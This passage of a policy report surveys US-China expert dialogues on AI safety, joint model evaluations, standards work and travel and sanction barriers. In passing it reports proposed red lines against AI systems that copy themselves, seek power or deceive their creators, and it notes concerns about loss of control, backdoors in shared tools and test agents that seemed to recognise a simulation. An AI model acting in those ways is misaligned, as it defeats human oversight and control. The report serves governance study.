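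CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records that at the first meeting, near Oxford, the scientists asked governments to prevent the worst outcomes of AI, rein in reckless competition and create an international process for coordination. The Bletchley summit opened the next day, and the United States and China both signed its declaration. The scientists' meeting can hardly have caused this, because diplomats must have settled most of the text by then.

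In Beijing in March 2024, Western and Chinese AI researchers proposed "red lines" for AI. For example, systems would not be allowed to copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help, or to unduly increase their own power, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. The researchers also wanted to rule out systems that deceive their creators or help people build weapons of mass destruction. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted that many of them had also signed an earlier red-lines statement, and it expected American opposition to prevent much action. By early December 2026, governments did not appear to have agreed on any red lines.

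IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice that September, was more detailed. It asked states to treat safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their competition over AI. It called for emergency agreements under which national authorities would register models, report incidents and plan for crises. Before releasing a model above a set level of capability, a developer would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that the model was safe. New funds would pay for research on verification and grow to a significant share of the world's spending on AI research. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on two years later resembles a small part of this plan, but it covers only those two countries and does not involve registering models.

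In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists discussed AI systems that deceive people. They called for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that outsiders could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known participants, also discussed AI safety with Chinese officials in private, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

Chinese leaders have since used similar language. In 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control", as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) noted. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) asks governments to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". But China had used almost the same phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, about two weeks before the scientists first met, so the scientists may have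 strengthened this concern in Beijing but did not introduce it.

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that this time the participants concentrated on attacks by people using AI. They warned that within a year, groups or individuals with very few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could. They wanted governments and developers to agree on the levels of hacking ability at which a company must test a model and delay its release, and to write these thresholds into "a legal compact". They also wanted companies that make DNA to order to be required to screen their orders.

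This agenda was narrower than the one in Venice and probably easier for governments, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to have such tools. By September, Bessent was also warning about cyber and biological weapons. But officials had many other sources for that worry, and there appears to be no public evidence that they got it from the scientists.

Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the London statement in English and Chinese, but the versions differ. In English, the signatories recommend that states "commit to prevention efforts", while in the official Chinese translation they recommend that states commit to working together on prevention. The English footnote defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, but the Chinese one defines them as actors without government authorisation.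 A private hacker under contract to an intelligence service could therefore count as a non-state actor in English but not in Chinese. This difference would matter in a treaty because Washington has long accused Beijing of using such contractors.

### Topics that both sides can discuss

Organisers need subjects on which the two countries agree enough to make progress. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for such subjects in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, that they collected in April 2024. The documents included regulations, technical standards, company papers and two draft laws by Chinese scholars. The researchers read each one line by line in its original language and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy they discussed. Two of them then separately rated how much the countries overlapped on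 each subject and settled their differences by discussion.

They found strong overlap on two risks: unreliable systems and systems that give users too little information about how they work. Overlap was also strong on two approaches to governance: using AI to improve safety and consulting a range of interested parties. It was weak on privacy, liability, risk assessments and the information that companies must disclose. Most other subjects, including dangerous capabilities and model testing, fell in between.

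The middle group contains some of the most useful material for negotiators. For example, both countries' documents mention chemical weapons but treat the danger differently. American officials asked whether AI makes such weapons easier to build than the internet already does. A Chinese government-linked institute tested whether models would produce text about hazardous chemicals, which it classed as illegal content alongside gambling and pornography. An American and a Chinese laboratory could therefore each report that a model had passed a chemical safety test, even though the two tests measured different things.

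The ratings depend on the researchers' judgment, and the researchers did not formally measure how consistently they sorted the passages. Their American material is also dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which has an interest in finding topics for dialogue. The study is still a good guide to where confusion is likely, but organisers would need to repeat it with current documents before choosing an agenda.

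Experts also have to avoid giving away secrets. In *Topics for track IIs*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Guest and Williams (2024) distinguished two ways this could happen. Participants might tell a rival how to build a more capable system, or reveal how capable their own side's systems already are.

The second kind of leak can happen by inference. If a participant mentions that a company has begun testing its models for a dangerous ability, the others may conclude that the models are close to having it. Safety research can also help a rival directly. For example, developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes the model easier to control but also more useful, including for military purposes.

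Guest and Williams nevertheless found many low-risk subjects. Experts can compare their experiences of regulation, discuss published research, refine red lines or work out what an international AI agency should do. Some technical subjects are also fairly safe, such as preventing accidents when several AI systems interact. Guest and Williams acknowledged that many of these conversations would be more productive if participants could mention unpublished findings.

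They did not examine espionage at the meetings themselves. The former official in the Thailand dialogue assumed that someone at every meeting was assigned to collect information on the Americans, and was not troubled by it. The official told DefenseScoop that the Americans wanted to get their message across, and an intelligence report would get it to Beijing faster. That reasoning may hold for American views on weapons testing, but it would not reassure a company with secrets to protect.

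### How ideas reach governments

Political scientists have studied how experts without formal power influence states. In 1992 Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject. Their members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Haas argued that leaders facing a complicated problem may not know what their country's interests require, so they ask experts. The experts' influence lasts if they gain posts in government. His best-known case was pollution in the Mediterranean. Marine scientists and ecologists gained influence in the governments of countries such as Algeria and Egypt, which then became more willing to control pollution.

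Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear weapons in the same year. In the 1950s and early 1960s, American strategists at universities and the RAND Corporation argued that enemies could share an interest in limiting weapons that tempt either side to strike first. Some of them advised or joined the Kennedy administration, and Soviet experts encountered their ideas at Pugwash and elsewhere. Adler traced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences back to this work. In his account, politicians still chose among the experts' ideas, often for political reasons.

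The Brookings and Tsinghua teams do not quite fit Haas's description because, although they share some concerns, they spent years establishing that they used basic terms differently. The scientists who sign the public statements fit it better, since they agree on what makes AI dangerous and what governments should do, though few of them hold office.

Some ideas reach governments through personal contacts. The American team in the Thailand dialogue met Pentagon officials before leaving and planned to see them again afterwards. A participant told DefenseScoop that former officials can "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and could only hope that the Chinese did something similar. Less is known about how this works in Beijing, though leaders there do invite experts to brief them. Concordia AI reported that Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned publicly in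 July about losing control of systems that improve themselves.

Kahl and Shanahan joined the dialogues after leaving government, whereas Adler's strategists took their ideas into government. Former officials have contacts and know what a ministry can accept, but their contacts become less useful as colleagues leave and administrations change.

Governments can also use a dialogue to test an idea, by asking an expert to mention it and watching how the other side reacts. In that case, the expert is delivering a message from officials.

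### Two claimed successes

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan said years of quiet unofficial talks had made the agreement possible, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, an NPR report from September 2026. Kahl told the Brookings panel, more cautiously, that the teams had reached the same view and were proud that the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest, the donor, traced the agreement to the glossary the teams had published three months earlier.

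The order of events fits these claims. Kahl's team and its Chinese counterpart had agreed on human control of nuclear weapons by April 2024, seven months before the presidents did.

But the US government had already adopted the principle in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same, so the dialogues did not need to persuade Washington. If they made a difference, it was probably in Beijing, where they may have convinced officials that the proposal was not a trap. No Chinese official seems to have confirmed this in public. In the report by Xiao and colleagues, Sun, a member of the Tsinghua team, describes the agreement as a consensus between the two presidents and does not credit the dialogue, though a Chinese scholar might be reluctant to claim credit for Xi's decision.

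The second claim is about military talks. China broke off most of them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran was the top China official on the National Security Council at the time. She told KPBS that the Americans had used unofficial dialogues to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on what topics. They then negotiated over these ideas through official channels. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the talks in November 2023.

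Beran's account is better evidence than Shanahan's claim because Beran worked inside the government and described the steps. But it comes from one side, and it does not show that the talks would have stayed suspended without the dialogues. Another obstacle had disappeared a few weeks before the summit, when China dismissed its defence minister, Li Shangfu, who was under American sanctions. Beran is also about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs unofficial dialogues. If the account is right, officials used the experts' meetings to prepare their own negotiation, which is different from experts changing a government's mind.

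Participants are generally unreliable judges of their own influence. They know what people said in the meeting, but usually not what else the officials read or why a leader agreed. They also have reputations and funding to protect, and are more likely to remember the few proposals that governments adopted than the many they ignored. An anonymous participant told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the agenda of the 2023 summit without unofficial dialogues. But ChatGPT had been famous for a year by then, and Biden had signed the executive order on AI two weeks before the summit, so the two presidents might well have discussed AI anyway.

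Government records would be stronger evidence, especially a dated draft or memo with wording that officials had not used before the dialogue. Separate interviews would also be stronger evidence if American and Chinese negotiators named the same meeting as the source of an idea. Adler and other historians could draw on memoirs and archives, but records of the 2024 agreement will probably stay closed for decades.

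Kahl's eight measures and the requests in the scientists' five statements are public, so researchers could record now which ones each government already supported, then check every year which ones it adopts. This would not prove that the dialogues caused anything, but the record would at least include the proposals that governments did not adopt.

### Doubts about the dialogues

People who attend these meetings tend to favour dialogue already, so agreement among them may not predict agreement between their governments, which also have to satisfy hawks, companies and armed forces. Shanahan, who spent a career in the Air Force, admits to being cynical at times but thinks the attempt is worthwhile. Sceptics may listen to retired officers like Shanahan when they would not listen to an academic. But the officers' presence does not make the group representative, and organisers could learn more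 by inviting a few people who oppose a deal.

Another worry is that Chinese participants are too close to the state to speak freely. The Tsinghua team includes the retired colonels, the unnamed members and a director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which Western analysts link to the Ministry of State Security. But Americans who want their ideas to reach Beijing need people with connections there. Concordia AI notes that Chinese experts' views are not official policy but help shape the debate inside China. The experts' ties to the state also make their agreement harder to interpret. When a Chinese expert says that humans must control nuclear weapons, the Americans may not know whether it is a personal judgment or a position that a ministry has cleared.

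Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration engages with the dialogues less than its predecessors did, which makes the work harder. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology who attended several in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, still found them substantive and heard people on both sides describe a shared sense of vulnerability. Experts can keep learning from each other without official attention, but their ideas are less likely to influence policy if few officials in Washington want to hear about the meetings.

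Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, faces this limit in a dialogue on economics that includes AI. He told KPBS that such talks can gain time and prepare for official ones, but they need some support from both governments and cannot make up for a "vacuum" of leadership. Supporters of the dialogues mostly agree. Xiao told the Brookings panel that the Tsinghua talks had met their original aims, but that tension between the two governments had limited what the talks could achieve. Before the September summit, Beran said the National Committee was waiting to see what the two presidents said about AI so it could open its next meeting with their words.

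## Shared research agendas, joint testing and technical standards

Experts from different countries can also help prepare for rules by working together on research agendas, tests or technical standards. These projects involve more engineers and company staff than most dialogues do, and outsiders can inspect the results. But making one country's technical work usable in another is hard, even between allies.

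### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore hosted meetings of AI researchers in April 2025 and May 2026 to agree on which safety problems most need research. The second, a two-day meeting, produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which came out in July with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

The writers started from recent lists of research priorities, including those in the 2025 edition and the International AI Safety Report. They sent a draft to all participants and to a steering committee of 14, then revised it several times after written comments and discussion at the meeting. They wanted the final text to contain points that researchers from different backgrounds broadly agreed on. Some of that agreement already existed, since the committee included all four scientists who had convened the International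 Dialogues on AI Safety.

The 2025 edition sorted research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition added a fourth, societal resilience, because misuse and accidents had shown that prevention was not enough. This area includes patching software flaws faster, screening DNA orders and sharing reports of serious incidents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were a particular worry. Users can often remove the safeguards from these models, and Bengio and colleagues put the best of them 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models.

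The 2026 edition also has a companion report on AI agents. It sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it, and compares them with rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. The main report includes a glossary, but its definitions are meant only for that report.

Bengio and colleagues identify "areas of mutual interest", subjects on which competitors lose little by working together. These include risk thresholds, standards for managing risk, some evaluations and some verification methods. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety. The researchers also want work on hardware that would let a company or a state prove it was keeping a promise without revealing trade secrets.

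The contributors included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. Other Chinese contributors were researchers from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. The list includes nobody from the US government or from DeepSeek or Moonshot, two of China's leading model developers.

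The Singapore meetings are therefore evidence against the claim that technical staff from both countries' companies have nowhere to meet. They have a steering committee and a secretariat, and have now taken place twice. But people contributed as individuals, so no company has promised to follow the agenda. The agenda is also of limited help to research funders because the summary for policymakers covers seven policy areas without ranking them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and so better research will do little unless developers have stronger reasons to use it.

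### The network of government institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the civil society project CADE reported that the members met in San Diego a little over a year later and confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

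The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The US standards agency, NIST, has since dropped it from the name of its AI consortium, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. The new emphasis may help, because governments that disagree about which risks matter can still agree on how to measure what a model does.

China is not a member, but Chinese specialists work in other forums, including an expert group of the World Internet Conference, which China hosts. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the group's report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025). Its contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, but none from the leading American developers. The group proposed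 a global system centred on the UN and did not test models.

### One model, three teams

The network's first joint exercise shows how easily competent teams can get different results from the same model. In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). All three teams ran two public benchmarks, or fixed sets of questions. One consisted of school mathematics problems, and the other was a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The American team also ran a third public benchmark, made up of exam questions in 14 languages. The teams' engineers met every week.

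On the mathematics test, each team showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight, but the Singaporean team at first scored 89.9%, compared with 96.4% for the American team and 94.8% for the British team.

The teams shared their code, read through the model's answers together and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text differently and allowed the model different amounts of space for its reasoning. If a model runs out of space before it states its answer, the program marks it wrong even if the reasoning was correct. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

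The teams deliberately wrote different instructions for the reading test. The British and Singaporean teams kept theirs basic. The Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning, gave more prescriptive instructions and spent time refining them. The American score was 82.7, the Singaporean 77.5 and the British 73.3.

These scores use a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

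On this test, precision is the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of words in the reference answer that appear in the model's. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "in Paris, France", recall is 1 but precision is only ⅓, so the answer scores 0.5. Telling the model to be brief could therefore raise its score without improving its understanding.

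If two governments had agreed to examine any model that scored above 80, the American team would have reported this one and the other two teams would not have, though nobody had cheated. The teams would not have known why their results differed if they had exchanged only their scores.

On the third benchmark, the model did much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. Some of that gap may have come from the test, because the American team had written its examples of reasoning in English for every language.

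Conditions for this exercise were unusually good. The countries were on friendly terms, the model was open, and the questions were public and fairly easy for the model, so the teams had little to hide from each other.

### What has to match

In its 2026 guide, the network says that evaluators must always score models the same way, or they will be comparing graders instead of models. They may vary the prompts to find out the most each model can do, because wording that suits one model may hold another back, but they should record what they changed and why.

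Free-text answers are hard to score identically. In the second joint exercise, in early 2025, institutes tested how two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, handled harmful requests in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of a third AI model, which acted as judge, with those of human reviewers. The judge and the reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 8.3% in French. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful content. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the reviewers found 81 unacceptable, and the judge missed 40 of them.

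Human reviewers also need common rules, partly because laws differ. One prompt involved copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, and the Canadian team pointed out that Canadian copyright in Eliot's work had expired in 2016. The same answer could therefore help someone break the law in one country but be harmless in another.

The model itself has to match, which is hard to ensure because two cloud companies can offer a model under the same name but run it differently. One might compress it to save computing power, for example, which can change what it can do. The network therefore tells evaluators in its guide to record the provider as well as the version. They should also record whether the safeguards were on, how much reasoning the model was allowed, and the "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are.

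The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two sets of tests. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the other on hacking. In the hacking tests, a higher temperature made one model perform significantly worse but had little effect on the other. Removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference to either model, which surprised the researchers. Joint testers therefore cannot assume that a setting that had little effect on one model will have little effect on the next.

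On 45 of the 79 tasks in the easier hacking benchmark, one model succeeded on some of its ten attempts and failed on others. A laboratory that counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds would report a much higher score than one that averages all ten.

Testing agents also requires a simulated world, which can contain errors. In the fraud and leaks tests, institutes translated about 1,000 software tools. A tool could fail if someone translated a name in the task but not in the tool. The researchers also saw a few agents that seemed to recognise the simulation. One helped produce false personal data but cautioned people to use such simulations responsibly.

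To make results comparable, evaluators have to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs and record the exact version of the testing software. The guide covers automated tests of what models can do, but leaves out most of the problems specific to testing agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and the interpretation of results. Two governments could therefore follow it closely, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model was dangerous.

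### Who runs the tests

Work varies among the network's members. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published records of all three exercises and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Australia ran its own tests in two exercises, while France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office did so in the third. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs.

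Kenya first reviewed answers in Kiswahili and later wrote ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them and designed the scoring. AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best able to notice the AI judges' mistakes had little control over those tools. Adan and colleagues cannot tell from the documents whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles, though Canada's case suggests that money does not fully explain them.

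This division of labour is efficient among countries that trust each other, but neither the United States nor China would accept a safety result that only the other had produced. Each would have to run the test itself and compare logs, much as the seismic data centres did. They could begin with open models and public test questions. The network's two main testing programs, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, are freely available, so a Chinese laboratory could repeat parts of the earlier exercises without joining the network.

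Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025. The members have kept meeting, most recently in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But general guidance can't replace regular trials, because a procedure that worked on mid-2025 models may not work on today's agents.

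### Standards bodies

American and Chinese engineers still meet regularly to write technical standards. A standard describes terms, methods or requirements in enough detail for companies in different countries to follow it. Most standards are voluntary, but governments can write them into law and customers can require them in contracts.

Three groups do much of the work on technical standards for AI. The first is a joint committee of ISO and IEC, two federations of national standards bodies. An American body provides the committee's secretariat, and the committee held its first full meeting in Beijing in 2018. The second is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that companies can join as paying members alongside governments. The third is the IEEE, a US-based professional association of engineers.

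At ISO and IEC, a country usually proposes a new standard, and the committee's members vote on whether to start. Experts nominated by national bodies then write a draft, which the committee revises. Countries then have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If it needs technical changes, countries vote again. The process typically takes about three years.

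Under its faster procedure, the ITU can approve a text about two months after the drafting group considers it ready, though drafting may take years. An IEEE ballot passes only if at least 75% of eligible voters return a vote and at least 75% of the votes for or against are in favour.

These bodies have already produced shared definitions, which are one kind of groundwork. ISO and IEC published a common AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in July 2022 after about four years of work. American and Chinese experts took part, and both countries can cite the same text, whereas the Brookings and Tsinghua teams produced parallel glossaries. But the standard does not define when an AI incident is serious enough to report to another government. ChatGPT came out four months after the standard was published, and the committee soon had to begin an amendment on generative AI.

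Taking part in international standards work is expensive. ISO and IEC do not pay the experts, so employers have to cover their time and travel for several years. Joining the ITU's standards work can cost a company tens of thousands of Swiss francs a year, though small firms and members from poorer countries get discounts. Huawei or Microsoft can afford to send engineers to every meeting, while a small charity or a university in a poor country usually cannot. Online meetings reduce travel costs but not the staff time required.

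National preparation can save some time. NIST's AI consortium writes "zero drafts", early texts that it submits to the standards process as a starting point for committees. Companies are also looking for a faster route. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to launch their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would have the inside knowledge that most standards committees lack, but all three companies are American, and Chinese developers would have little reason to adopt its standards if they had no part in writing them.

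### Which technical work rivals can share

Guest and Williams looked for subjects that people could discuss without leaking secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar question about joint research. It considers four dangers of such work: making AI more capable everywhere, helping a rival catch up, exposing other sensitive information, and giving someone a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

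They then applied these criteria to four areas of work: verification, evaluation, protocols and infrastructure. Verification here means checking a claim already made, such as a company's claim that it trained a model on a particular dataset. Finding out what data the company used, without such a claim to check, is evaluation. Protocols are written procedures and good practices, including standards. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for research.

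| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Exposure of secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely in most cases | Possible if checks reveal unknown properties of a model | Inspectors might learn about chips or security | Backdoors could fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal if they codify shared knowledge | Avoidable | Little direct harm, but states may push their own interests |
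| Infrastructure | Possible, perhaps small | Possible, but partners could notice | Possible if it builds on national systems | Backdoors and misuse of computing power |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect, as developers chase scores | Techniques that draw out a model's abilities may also improve it | High for hacking, low for bias | Joint tests may give access to models and systems |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be easier for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. They did not rank the areas within each pair or rule out work on the harder two. The institutes' network began with shared testing tools and joint evaluations, which made sense among friendly governments but may be the wrong starting point for the United States and China. A common definition of an AI incident, which Bucknall and colleagues list under protocols, would be easier and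 would also be useful for the new incident channel.

The favourable view of verification depends on which methods the partners choose. Research on measuring how much computing power a company used to train a model need not reveal how the model works, but inspecting a data centre might reveal its security systems. Partners could reduce the danger of backdoors by developing verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws. They might also copy the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of limited resolution.

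Much of this verification technology is still too immature for a treaty to rely on. Bucknall and colleagues found that mathematical methods for proving how software behaves were inadequate for language models, and that secure ways of verifying how chips are used were at an early stage. Verification is a good subject for joint research because neither side has a finished method to protect, and each would have more reason to trust a method that both had helped to build.

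Another limit is that the ranking rests on the researchers' reasoning and historical examples, not on measurements of the risks. They also did not compare the benefits of the four areas, and a subject can be safe because it matters little. Bengio and colleagues draw on this paper for their idea of mutual interest, and Bengio is an author of both texts, so the two are not independent opinions. Their lists of subjects that are safe to share differ slightly, since the Singapore text includes some risk evaluations.

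### Does shared safety research speed up AI?

Sceptics object that safety research often makes AI more capable, so a country that shares it may be strengthening a rival. For example, evaluators found that telling a model to think step by step improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. In the joint reading test, the team that put the most effort into its prompts got the highest score. A detailed test for a dangerous ability can also guide anyone who wants to build a model with that ability.

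This makes joint evaluation awkward, because two teams can explain a difference in their scores only by showing each other their prompts and settings, which may be the techniques they want to protect. After the San Diego meeting, the network's members still had not settled what evaluators should share and what they should keep private, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

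A second version of the objection is that joint research might speed up AI development everywhere, even if neither country gained on the other. Bucknall and colleagues note that this could be a reason not to do the research at all, even alone, so it is not a specific argument against working with a rival.

Sharing can also be in the leading country's interest. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. An accidental detonation would have endangered both countries, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. AI safety methods, such as training on people's ratings, are often harder to separate from the abilities a rival might want.

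The objection is therefore strong for training methods and ways of getting the best performance out of a frontier model, but much weaker for common definitions, formats for test logs and incident reports, or tools for checking claims. Two rivals could practise evaluations together on open models and harmless tasks, then apply the agreed procedure separately to their own closed models. Each would still need a way to check that the other had done so.

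## What keeps experts from meeting

Engineers who want to compare test logs or draft a definition together need to be able to meet and talk freely. Visa officers, sanctions, company lawyers or the cost of a flight can prevent this. A host can avoid some of these obstacles by choosing another city or a narrower agenda, but others remain until a government changes its rules.

### Visas and travel

AI researchers do much of their networking at a few large annual conferences. One of the most important is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), run by a foundation based in San Diego. It usually draws tens of thousands of people, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). A scientist who cannot get a visa for the host country can still publish a paper at the conference, but cannot talk with other researchers there in person.

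African researchers have had trouble getting visas for conferences for years. In 2019 the BBC reported that Canada had refused visas to more than a dozen people who planned to attend a workshop for Black researchers at the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver. Another leading conference, ICLR, chose Addis Ababa for 2020, partly because of such refusals. That meeting moved online because of the pandemic, and ICLR first met in Africa in 2023, in Kigali. In June 2025 the United States barred or restricted entry by citizens of 19 countries, ten of them African, and lengthened the list that December.

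Organisers have responded by adding sites. NeurIPS opened a second site in Mexico City in 2025, citing visa difficulties as well as crowding. The 2026 conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, with satellite sites in Atlanta and Paris. Of its 102 workshops, 48 are in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta (NeurIPS, 2026). A researcher who cannot enter the United States could attend in Sydney or Paris instead. But two people who need to talk may end up at different sites, and Sydney is 16 hours ahead of Atlanta, so working days in the two cities barely overlap.

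Adding meeting sites works better for a conference of thousands than for a working group of 20, which needs everyone in one place. But a small group can more easily choose a country that will admit all its members, such as Singapore or one of the neutral countries where the Brookings and Tsinghua teams meet.

A neutral city does not help if a scientist's own government objects to the trip. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that Washington would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, so it is unclear how many people received or followed this advice. *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026),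 a Reuters story published in The Standard, mentions a firmer measure. China reportedly barred two executives of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving the country while regulators reviewed its sale to Meta. Meeting in Singapore would reduce the fear of arrest in America, but the host country could not lift a Chinese exit ban.

Some scientists stay away even though no rule stops them. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. Scientists in the United States partly blame the China Initiative, a programme the first Trump administration ran against economic espionage, which ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage. A professor at an American public university said it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

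These are personal impressions, but publication data are consistent with them. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that US-Chinese collaboration on AI peaked in 2019. The pandemic probably explains part of the decline that followed.

### Sanctions, export rules and the NeurIPS dispute

American export controls restrict less discussion than many researchers seem to assume. They generally do not cover published papers, open conference talks or basic research intended for publication. They do cover controlled technology shared privately, and explaining it to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States. Companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, such as Huawei, cannot receive many American goods and technologies without a licence, but the listing does not ban conversation. The Treasury's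 list of Specially Designated Nationals is stricter, because Americans may not do business with anyone on it or provide them with most services.

A platform can keep a meeting within export law by publishing its content openly. Engineers can discuss unfinished work more frankly in a closed session, but they lose that legal protection, so somebody has to check the topics beforehand.

Confusion over these lists caused the NeurIPS dispute of 2026. On 23 March the organisers published a handbook for authors. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* quotes its rule that NeurIPS could not accept or publish submissions from anyone on the SDN list or affiliated with someone on it. But the handbook linked to a US government search tool that also covers many other restrictions. Chinese scientists concluded that NeurIPS was banning every institution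 in the database, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, and Huawei, a former sponsor of the conference.

The China Computer Federation responded on 25 March by urging Chinese researchers not to submit papers or provide services to NeurIPS, and threatened to drop the conference from its recommended list. The Chinese Association of Automation called for a boycott the next day. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science professionals, stopped taking applications for funding to attend the conference. It also said that papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 would not count as representative work in its evaluations.

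NeurIPS reversed its policy the same day. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blamed a miscommunication between its foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never meant to restrict participation more than the law required. It corrected the link and said its policy now matched those of other international conferences. Institutions that US law bars remain excluded.

The wider ban ended after four days, but CAST kept its penalty. In April a Chinese scientist who had helped run past reviews told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. This matters to the conference because in 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented there, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor. The break is not complete, since the 2026 organising committee includes people from Peking University and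 the Chinese company Ant Group. The number of Chinese papers in Sydney will measure the boycott better than interviews from April.

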